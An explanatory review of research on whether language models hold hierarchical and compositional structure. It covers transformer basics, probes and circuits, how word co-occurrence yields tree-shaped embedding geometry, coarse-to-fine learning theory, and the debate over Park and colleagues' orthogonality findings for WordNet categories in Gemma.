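# Hierarchical and compositional structure in language model representations

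## What is claimed when a language model is called a network of networks?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it to predict what comes next, so it learns entirely from which words go together. Researchers who study hierarchical and compositional structure ask whether this training produces something more orderly inside the network, where concepts belong to broader concepts, phrases contain other phrases, small mechanisms feed into larger ones, and parts combine by rule. "Network of networks" is a loose name for a model organized in these ways.

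### From text to the next word

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; "unbelievable" might become three of them. *Next-token prediction* means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights over a vast number of such examples so that the real continuation becomes more probable. Chatbots then get further training on conversations and human ratings.

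Most language models use a design called the *transformer*. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer refines the vectors using the same two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still favour because of its size, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). A larger open model from OpenAI has 36 layers with 64 heads each (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

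An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds in a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head might bring information from "class" to "it".

An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) handles one token's vector at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its neurons as pattern detectors. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by how closely the incoming vector matches the neuron's pattern. For example, one neuron might respond at the end of "Eiffel Tower" and add a vector that favours "Paris".

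Both kinds of part add their output to the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that passes up through the layers. In gpt-oss-120b this vector is 2,880 numbers long at every layer. If an early head adds the information that the subject of a sentence is plural, that information stays available to every layer above unless a later part cancels it.

The *unembedding*, at the top of the model, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary (201,088 of them in gpt-oss-120b). The model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with each vector to get a score for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", the score for "are" should be higher than the score for "is".

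The fact that every part *adds* has a consequence that is easy to miss. Ferrando and colleagues work it out for a toy transformer with two layers, each reduced to a single matrix. Call the matrices *A* and *B* and the starting vector *x*. The first layer turns *x* into *x + xA*. The second layer multiplies that sum by *B* and adds the result, so what reaches the unembedding is

*x + xA + xB + xAB*.

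The term *x* skips both layers, and *xA* and *xB* each pass through only one. Only *xAB* comes from the second layer acting on the first layer's output. Because *xAB* could be close to zero, stacking layers doesn't guarantee layered computation, and researchers have to measure it. Elhage and colleagues proposed one measure in 2021, which divides the size of the product *AB* by the size of *A* times the size of *B*.

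### Reading and changing what is inside

A *representation* is the vector a model holds for a token at a given layer. A *feature* is a direction in the space of such vectors that represents an interpretable property, such as "the subject is plural". This is a working definition, and Ferrando and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from components: a component, such as a head or a neuron, is a place where computation happens, while a feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. Features need not correspond one-to-one with components. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among the field's core concepts, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers try to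 separate overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property off a representation. To look for grammatical number, they run many sentences with singular and plural subjects through the model, record the vectors at one layer, fit the probe on some of them and check its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this gap with an analogy. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

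Researchers therefore use *interventions*, in which they change an internal value and observe the effect on the output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying the output of one MLP from a run on one prompt into a run on another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Researchers can also combine interventions with probes. Suppose a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner propose checking whether the probe reads "plural" at that point, then shifting the vector towards "singular" while leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then produces the correct verb, there is decent evidence that it had represented the wrong grammatical number and that this caused the mistake.

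A *circuit* is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a task. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a well-known example that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. This circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven functional groups, and completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A related tool, the attribution graph, maps which features drove which others on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of tracing to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

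### Six claims in one phrase

"Network of networks" has no agreed technical meaning when applied to language models. It does in physics, where *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao et al., 2010) studies separate networks that depend on each other, so that a failure in one can cause failures in the next. The sense meant here is closer to one from cognitive linguistics. *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022) takes from that field the idea that a single node at one level of analysis is a whole network at another. For example, an idiom is one item among idioms and also an arrangement of words.

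There is a literal reading too, and it is true but not very interesting. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, of which the model uses four for any given token. So OpenAI's engineers built 4,608 small networks into the large one. The disputed claims concern organisation that nobody designed and that training may or may not have produced. There are at least six of them:

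1. Co-occurrence becomes geometry. "Cat" and "dog" both turn up near "vet" more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. If the distances between vectors bore no relation to the counts in the text, this would be false.
2. Concepts are nested. Closeness can't establish this, because closeness runs both ways and membership doesn't: every owl is a bird, but most birds are not owls. A test has to find something lopsided in how the vectors relate.
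3. Later layers build on earlier ones. In the toy model above, this is the claim that *xAB* matters. If researchers spoil an early result, the later steps that depend on it should go wrong.
4. Features form groups and circuits. This is really a pair of claims, and the weaker one is easier to show. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, linked features that are active together in two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, and found communities and hubs. But features can be active together without either affecting the other, so a community of that kind is not yet a circuit.
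5. Different tasks reuse the same circuits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that look like reusable units, for jobs such as copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of held-out prompts. That is a real result about a minority of prompts.
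6. The parts combine into new inferences. The training text says in one place that Dallas is in Texas and in another that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model should then be able to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, even if no document ever put the two facts together.

Evidence for one item on this list does not establish the next. Finding a family tree of animals in a model's unembedding supports the claim about geometry and perhaps the one about nesting, but it does not show whether any circuit uses the tree.

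### Taxonomic, phrase and computational hierarchy

The word "hierarchy" causes trouble of its own, because researchers apply it to three arrangements that can exist apart.

*Taxonomic hierarchy* is nesting by kind or by place, as in owl, bird, animal. A transformer without any layers would send each token's starting vector straight to the unembedding. Training could still place the vectors for owls and hawks in one region, inside a larger region for animals. But the model would predict from one token at a time, so it could not detect phrases, and none of its steps would take another step's result as input.

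*Phrase hierarchy* is nesting by part and whole: words make up phrases, and phrases make up clauses. Brackets show it in bare form. In "( )" some pairs sit inside another pair, and none of them is a *kind* of anything. A single attention head that gave all earlier brackets equal weight could tell whether more had opened than closed, in one step, with no layer building on another. That is a thin grasp of nesting, but it is enough to separate this sense from the other two. (Real models are less tidy. *Failure by Interference* (2025) puts their errors with balanced parentheses down to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones.)

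In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer "cabinet", because "to the cabinet" is a phrase inside the subject. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, point out that a model that only counts runs of up to four words cannot get this right, because no such run contains both "keys" and "are". In the results they show for sentences of this type, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so in 79% of cases when it was singular. People were 85% accurate on the task. Such tests need careful design. Futrell and Mahowald also cite work by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues in which a simple word-counting model did surprisingly well on BLiMP, a popular set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that turned out to be poorly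 controlled for word frequencies.

*Computational hierarchy* means that later steps of processing take the results of earlier steps as input. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic arrangement, in which a head in the first layer adds something to the residual stream and a head in the second layer reads it. Copying works this way and doesn't require kinds or phrases. Given the nonsense string "dax wug fep dax", the two heads together can predict "wug", which neither could do alone. The first-layer head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "wug" carries the mark "dax". The second-layer head, at the final "dax", attends to the earlier token with that mark and predicts "wug".

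### Nesting is not composition

*Composition* means combining separately learned parts by a rule that gives correct results for new combinations. Hierarchy in any of the three senses doesn't guarantee composition. A model could classify Jerry and Paul under "person" and "love" under "emotion", yet represent "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" identically because it lacks a rule for who loves whom. Composition doesn't require nesting either. Colour and shape don't contain one another, but a model whose training examples included red squares and blue circles has combined the two if it then handles a blue square correctly.

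Millière and Buckner's survey describes experiments on synthetic languages by Yao and Koller (2022). Standard transformers were nearly perfect when a test put known words into new places within familiar structures, but they failed almost completely when it nested prepositional phrases more deeply than the training examples had. Training on nested examples had not, by itself, produced a rule for nesting. It is unclear how strongly the results support this conclusion, because Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) traced such failures to accidental regularities in the benchmark's notation and improved performance significantly by removing them.

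### Only correlations?

This debate continues an older one about what a learner can get from the statistics of text. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957, in a passage that Futrell and Mahowald quote, that being grammatical is not the same as being statistically close to English. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and its reversal is not, but presumably neither had ever occurred, so he expected any statistical model to rule out both. Present-day sceptics focus more on meaning and reasoning than on grammar. Bender and Koller (2020), as Millière and Buckner report them, hold that a system with access only to text cannot learn what the text means. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, in order to oppose it, a broader doubt that models rely on word-sequence statistics or on a wide collection of rules of thumb built on shallow correlations.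 Millière and Buckner respond that it is a mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy, to infer that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. The training objective shaped the model but does not describe what the model came to contain. Kelly compares calling these models pattern matchers to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain why the river carved this valley and not another. The reply is sound, but it establishes less than some of its supporters would like, because an objective that allows for nested concepts and reusable circuits also allows for a very large collection of shortcuts. Sceptics can point to models that succeed on a task and then fail when someone rewords it. Which of the two a given model contains depends on what training does with the correlations in text, starting with the simplest ones,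 between pairs of words.

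## How can word co-occurrence alone produce a hierarchy of concepts?

Words that are close in a taxonomy tend to appear together in text, so a model can form a hierarchy from the co-occurrence counts of many word pairs taken together. A single count, such as how often "owl" appears near "bird", doesn't show that an owl is a kind of bird. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) worked out what arrangement of vectors this tendency should produce, then looked for it in a language model.

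### From counts to vectors

Raw counts are misleading because common words appear near everything, so researchers compare each count with chance. Let *P(i, j)* be the probability that a pair of neighbouring words drawn from the text is the pair *i* and *j*, and let *P(i)* and *P(j)* be the separate probabilities of the two words. The ratio

*R = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))*

is 1 for unrelated words and 3 for words that meet three times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm of *R* is the pair's *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI.

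PMI is awkward for words that never meet, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Nava and Wyart therefore use a close relative that always stays between −2 and 2:

*M(i, j) = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)*.

Unrelated words score 0. The pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance scores 1, compared with a PMI of about 1.1, and a pair that never appears together scores −2. This score and PMI are nearly equal when words co-occur about as often as chance. The normalized co-occurrence matrix is a table of these scores, with a row and a column for every word.

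Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives each word one vector and has no layers or attention heads. It passes through a text, aligning the vectors of words that appear together and pushing apart those of unrelated words. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that this procedure implicitly factorizes a matrix of PMI values. At the optimum, the dot product of a word's vector with a neighbour's is their PMI minus log *k*, where *k* is the number of randomly drawn words contrasted with each real neighbour. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese sharpened this result in 2025, showing that training word2vec is approximately the same as finding vectors whose dot products reproduce *M* with the smallest total squared error. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reviews their result.

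The known solution to that problem uses the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector here is a pattern of scores, one for each word. Each word's row of *M* gives the weights for a sum of all the words' scores. A pattern is an eigenvector if, for every word, this weighted sum equals the word's own score times the same fixed number, called the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the matrix. A model with *d* dimensions uses the *d* patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues as the axes of its word vectors. Each word's coordinate along an axis is its score in that pattern (once the pattern has length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue.

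### A tree of seven words

WordNet is a database that links English nouns to broader categories, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". Nava and Wyart assume that the entry of *M* for two words depends only on the number of links between them in WordNet, and shrinks as that number grows. They checked this on English Wikipedia by sampling 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 links. The average entry fell roughly exponentially, with each additional link reducing it to about 29% of its previous value. Individual pairs vary around these averages, and the theory does not model that variation.

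This explanation assumes that the hierarchy is already present in how words co-occur. People write about related things together, and vectors learned from their text reflect that pattern.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a slower decay, in which the entry for two words halves with every link between them. Suppose "organism" is at the top of a tree of seven words, with "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Words *d* links apart have the entry 2 to the power −*d*, so a word paired with itself gets 1. "Plant" and "flower" get 1/2, "flower" and "tree" get 1/4 (one link up and one down), "plant" and "bird" get 1/8, and "flower" and "bird" get 1/16.

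Another pattern gives "flower" +1, "tree" −1 and every other word 0. For "flower" the weighted sum is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and for "tree" it is 1/4 − 1 = −0.75. Each of the other five words is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so the two contributions cancel and the word stays at 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.75, which is its eigenvalue. The matching pattern for "bird" and "fish" also has eigenvalue 0.75.

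For plants against animals, give "plant", "flower" and "tree" +1, give "animal", "bird" and "fish" −1, and leave "organism" at 0.

- For "plant", its own side contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. The animal side subtracts 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The result is 1.5.
- For "flower", its own side contributes 1/2 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.75. The animal side subtracts 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4. The result is again 1.5.
- "Tree" matches "flower", the three animal words give −1.5, and "organism" stays at 0 because the two sides cancel.

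So this eigenvalue is 1.5, twice that of the finer splits. "Plant" and "flower" have exactly the same score only because of the halving rule. At other rates, the scores on one side differ in size but keep the same sign. The largest eigenvalue, about 2.64, belongs to a pattern that is positive for every word and so separates none of the branches. Three weaker patterns, with eigenvalues of about 0.66, 0.38 and 0.32, contrast the levels of the tree.

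These are the coordinates that the four strongest patterns give each word:

| Word | Overall (2.64) | Plant or animal (1.5) | Flower or tree (0.75) | Bird or fish (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.73 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0 |
| tree | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.61 | 0 |
| bird | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.61 |
| fish | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.61 |

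With only two dimensions, the vectors would separate plants from animals but leave "flower" and "tree" in the same place. Two more dimensions separate those two words. The table also gives some evidence of the asymmetry that nesting requires, even though the counts themselves are symmetric, because "plant" is at zero on the axis that separates the kinds of plant. This evidence is weak, since "bird" is also at zero on that axis.

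### Why the broad splits come first

Nava and Wyart's two theorems extend this to perfect binary trees of any depth, in which every word above the bottom row has exactly two children.

Their first theorem shows that whenever *M* depends only on distance in the tree, its eigenvectors can be chosen so that each takes one of two forms. Some vary only with depth, giving the same score to all the words on a level. Each of the others belongs to a single branching point. It is zero outside the two branches below that point, and its values on one branch are the negatives of those on the other. This second form is possible because of the cancellation in the example. Swapping the two branches leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so their contributions to any word outside them cancel.

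The second theorem ranks the patterns by eigenvalue, assuming the entries are positive and shrink with distance. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue varies with depth and is positive throughout. At each branching point, the strongest pattern is positive everywhere on one side and negative everywhere on the other. The eigenvalue of the strongest pattern is at least as large for a taller branch as for a shorter one.

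The seven words show how the last part works. Splitting plants from animals involves two levels of words, and with each level scaled to length 1 the calculation reduces to a two-by-two matrix:

| | Plant and animal | The four words below |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant and animal** | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| **The four words below** | 0.53 | 1.125 |

The top-left entry equals the eigenvalue for "flower" against "tree", because it is the eigenvalue "plant" and "animal" would have if they were siblings with no words beneath them. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can't be smaller than that of a square block in its top-left corner. The matrix for a taller branch contains the matrix for a shorter one as such a block, so the order holds at every level of the tree.

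This guarantees that broad splits are no weaker than narrow ones, but the margin may be small. The ratio is 2 in the example, and about 1.5 if the calculation uses the decay that Nava and Wyart measured on Wikipedia. The margin matters because random scatter in the counts blends patterns whose eigenvalues are close. The proofs also cover regular trees with more than two branches at each point, but WordNet's branches differ in size and shape, so the theorems only approximately apply to it.

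### Tests on Wikipedia and on Gemma

To test whether the approximation is good enough, Nava and Wyart needed many small, regular trees of real words. They kept nouns that appear in WordNet, form a single token in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B, and could be matched to one clear sense, which left 11,735 word-sense pairs. Where WordNet gives a noun several parents, they kept the one that placed the word deepest, and they closed the gaps left by excluded words. They then sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words uniformly from all the valid ones, taking up to 5,000 for each root word. Only 21 words had enough suitable descendants to serve as roots.

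For every tree, the researchers compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of the real vectors. The patterns "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" have the same eigenvalue, so any blend of the two is an equally good eigenvector, and the eigenvectors can't be matched one by one. The researchers therefore took the top *k* eigenvectors from each side and measured how much the spaces they span overlap. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and unrelated spaces score *k*/15 on average. As a baseline, they randomly reassigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary. A stricter version shuffled only the 15 vectors inside each tree, which keeps the same vectors but changes which word each one belongs to.

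Nava and Wyart took their "word2vec" vectors directly from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix instead of running word2vec. This half of the test therefore shows whether real, noisy counts keep enough of the tree for the theory to work. The overlap was well above the shuffled baselines for trees under "organism" and "cognition", and across the eligible roots in general, so the counts do keep enough of it.

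Gemma is a harder test because its vectors were not built from a co-occurrence matrix. Nava and Wyart rescaled its unembedding vectors so that no direction dominated just because it had a larger spread. The overlap between these vectors and the predictions was also well above the baselines, and the result held with a different formula for the decay. Smaller trees of seven words allowed them to test 144 roots, and for most of these the alignment was higher than under the stricter shuffle. Vectors generated from the fitted decay alone also reproduced a pattern that Park and colleagues had reported in language models, in which the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector.

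In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was still above the baselines but much weaker than in the unembedding. Nava and Wyart fed the models single words such as "Cat" and didn't search for the best layer, so their method could partly explain the weaker result. It could also mean that the hierarchy is mostly in the unembedding vectors.

Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. That is hard to dispute for vectors computed from counts alone, but for Gemma it is an inference from resemblance. A transformer that arranged its vocabulary as a tree because the tree improved its predictions could pass the same test, and they acknowledge having no theory of how transformer training would produce the pattern. The best evidence for their reading of Gemma would come from changing the co-occurrences in a training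 text and checking whether the tree changed with them.

Training could plausibly link word co-occurrence to a model's unembedding vectors. According to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each training step pulls the unembedding vector of the correct next token towards the model's final vector at that position and pushes the vectors of all other tokens away. If "owl" and "hawk" tend to complete similar sentences, training pulls their vectors in similar directions. But the final vector depends on the whole preceding context, which a table of word pairs doesn't record. Context matters most for ambiguous words, which the test left out.

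### Circles and maps from the same counts

The co-occurrence matrix can produce several shapes, including a tree. If the words lie on a ring instead, as the four seasons do, the same halving rule gives neighbouring seasons 1/2 and opposite ones 1/4. The pattern that scores spring +1, autumn −1 and the others 0 then has the eigenvalue 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, as does the pattern that scores summer +1, winter −1 and the others 0. Using these two patterns as axes places the seasons in order around a circle, a quarter turn apart.

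Karkada and colleagues prove the general version. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year, and plotting the two slowest waves against each other gives a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. Places give slow waves in two dimensions, which is why a linear probe can recover something close to a map. They found the predicted shapes in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a later model than the Gemma 2B used in the taxonomy tests.

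Their most informative experiment removed the expected source of the circle, the co-occurrence of months with each other. They set every month-to-month entry in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and recomputed the vectors in 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left out "May" because it is also a verb.) The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse holds for "beach", so the rest of the vocabulary determines each month's position. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

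This makes the account more robust. If taxonomies behave in the same way, "owl" and "bird" need never appear together, as long as both appear near "nest" and "feathers". Nava and Wyart didn't test such a deletion for a taxonomy, so this remains a prediction.

The same experiments show that topic coverage and tokenization also shape the vectors, so geometry that looks like knowledge of the world can have another source. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Gemma 2 2B reads years digit by digit and represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as unusually similar. Its strongest pattern for US states separated those with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues dropped it from their maps.

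Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) analysed a related case, word analogies, in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They considered words that differ in attributes with two values, such as male and female. In this case, each leading eigenvector encodes one attribute, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

### Does training proceed from coarse to fine?

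So far, "coarse to fine" has described the sizes of eigenvalues in a finished set of vectors. An older theory addresses the separate question of whether a network also *learns* broad distinctions before narrow ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and must output its properties, such as "can move" and "can fly". The network is linear, so it multiplies the input by one matrix of weights and the result by another, with no other operation in between.

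They broke the table of items and properties into patterns, much as above. In their example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a pattern of strength *s* in a time of about

*(τ / s) ln(s / ε)*,

where *τ* is a constant set by the learning rate and *ε* is the small starting value. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, doubling the strength halves the time. Each distinction stays almost absent for a while and then appears quickly, with animal against plant arriving before bird against fish.

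The stages depend on having two matrices. In the equations for learning, the change in each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix, so both change slowly while they are small, and the strongest patterns are learned first. Saxe and colleagues show that with a single matrix, all the patterns approach their final strength at the same relative rate and the stages disappear. Hierarchical data alone is therefore not enough to produce learning in stages.

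Their network also had an advantage over a language model, because its training supplied each item's properties directly. Two later works reduce this difference but don't eliminate it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the mathematics to a simplified next-token predictor with a squared-error loss, and finds that the strengths of the patterns during training closely follow the predicted curve. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a one-layer transformer on 92 sentences of the form "robin can fly". It first learned to predict the missing word from the word just before it, so after "can" it predicted some ability. It later learned to use attention to account for which creature the sentence was about. The similarities it learned among its eight items had an average correlation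 of 0.73 with those in ten open language models. That is encouraging for such a small model, but Jones and McClelland derived their sentences from an existing taxonomy of living things.

He and colleagues measured when broad categories appear in a full-sized model trained on ordinary text. They trained probes on the unembedding vectors of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, to recognize 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. The categories became readable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, well before a language model learns most of what it eventually learns. Because the probes test only one level of breadth, they show when broad categories appear but not whether the model separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

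## How do models represent that one concept falls under another?

A probe can pick out animal words from a model's vectors without showing how "bird" relates to "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus another vector at right angles to it.

### Why the step should be at right angles

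Park and colleagues start from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the final residual stream should make animal words more probable without affecting other distinctions. For example, it shouldn't favour "owl" over "salmon", because then it would partly be a vector for "bird".

Adding the animal vector changes each token's score by that token's dot product with the animal vector. "Owl" and "salmon" therefore gain equally only if their dot products are equal. The theory requires the dot product to be the same positive number, *b*, for every animal word and 0 for every other word. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet this requirement only approximately.

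This settles the vector's direction. They set its length so that its dot product with itself is also *b*, and then prove that for a parent vector *p* and a child vector *c*,

*p · (c − p) = 0*.

Suppose "animal" is (2, 0) and "bird" is (2, 1). The step from animal to bird is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector because their dot product is 0. The reverse step, (0, −1), is not perpendicular to the bird vector because their dot product is −1. This asymmetry seems to be what a test for nesting needs. The theory also places sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, at the corners of a polytope.

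Stretching a space changes the angles in it, so the theory needs a rule for measuring them. Park and colleagues use the *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Language and sex are two such concepts, since a writer can change the language of a text without changing the sex of the person it describes. They estimate this inner product by *whitening* the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary is spread equally in every direction. An opposite adjustment to the final residual stream keeps the model's predictions the same.

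### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. Each category's word list included the words of all its subcategories. They fitted a vector to 70% of each list with a version of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates a category's words from the rest while keeping those words close together. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out nouns fell to about 0. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

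They also calculated that adding one of these vectors, the step from "plant" to "animal", raises the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changes those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The second change varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.2, which corresponds to more than a threefold change in the odds. Both results depend only on the unembedding vectors, not on the prompt, so the calculation doesn't test anything that happens in the layers.

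The main prediction is that a parent's vector is at a right angle to the step from the parent to its child, so the cosine of the angle between them should be 0. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy and far from 0 when a randomly chosen category replaced the parent. This comparison is a weaker test than it appears, because unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles to each other. If two such vectors have equal length, the step from the first to the second has a cosine of about −0.71 with the first.

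The shuffled vectors were a more serious problem. They no longer carried any meaning, but the cosines were still close to 0.

### What the right angles leave standing

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues gave an argument that accounts for this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024). They imagine a vocabulary of six letters in a space of six dimensions, where whitening can make all six vectors exactly perpendicular. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If the vector for a category is the average of its words' vectors, "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) on the first three axes and "lant" is (1, 0, 0). The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. The step from one to the other is therefore at right angles to "blegg", although both categories are nonsense. (The post adds the vectors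 instead of averaging them, which would give −2 instead of 0, but Park and colleagues' rule for lengths requires the average.)

Whitening can't make all of Gemma 2B's token vectors perpendicular, because there are about 256,000 of them in only 2,048 dimensions. It can still bring most of them close, since the cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions is typically about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on made-up categories of about 100 random objects each, and on an untrained unembedding, and got similar pictures. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The polytopes are the weakest evidence, because a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form the corners of a shape with no other vector inside it. Finding such a shape for mammals, birds and fish therefore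 doesn't show how the model represents animals.

The argument depends on the child's words also being among the parent's words. Park and colleagues broke this link in one version of the test by building each category's vector from a separate random 70% of that category's words. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and the parent had twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine would then be about −0.24 instead of 0. With shuffled vectors, the measured cosines moved to around −0.2, but with Gemma's real vectors they stayed close to 0. So the real vectors have some structure that doesn't come from whitening or overlapping word lists.

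That structure may not be a hierarchy, because it could arise whenever the words in each small category have similar vectors. Suppose all bird words lie near (1, 0) and all tool words near (0, 1), and someone invents the parent category "birds and tools". The parent's vector is about (0.5, 0.5), and the step from it to "bird" is (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the parent's vector. Using only 70% of the words changes little, because the bird words are all much alike. An arbitrary parent can therefore pass the test as well as a natural one, and the nesting comes from the word lists that the researchers supplied.

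The similarity between sibling categories is better evidence. In Gemma, the vectors for siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" were similar, and across the noun hierarchy, vectors were more similar the closer their categories were in WordNet. Shuffling preserved the similarity between parents and children, which share words, but removed it between siblings, which mostly don't. A model that stored birds, mammals and tools as unrelated clusters would not show this pattern.

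Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real but dispute its cause, because vectors they built only from the decay of co-occurrence have nearly the same right angles. That result held with separate 70% samples, and the cosines differed clearly from those for shuffled parents.

When category vectors are simple averages, the condition for a right angle is that birds resemble animals in general as much as animals resemble one another. In a regular tree, words on the bottom level all have the same average closeness to the rest of that level, so the condition holds there. Words higher up are closer to the others on average, so a category that mixes levels satisfies the condition only roughly. Nava and Wyart's cosines were likewise not exactly 0, even without noise in the counts.

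Right angles in Gemma's unembedding are therefore not evidence that the model has a mechanism for handling hierarchy. Gemma could still use them, but finding out requires studying what its layers compute. Nava and Wyart also found that their tree pattern in Gemma did not depend on whitening, unlike the right angles that Golechha and colleagues criticize.

### From child to parent in the middle layers

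A single fixed vector for "bird" is at best an approximation. A token has one unembedding vector, but its representation in the middle layers changes with the prompt. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured these changes in 23 models from six families by comparing a word's representation after a neutral phrase ("Thinking of the following concept") with its representation after phrases about properties such as its category or sensory qualities. Each word's representation moved in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. The directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones.

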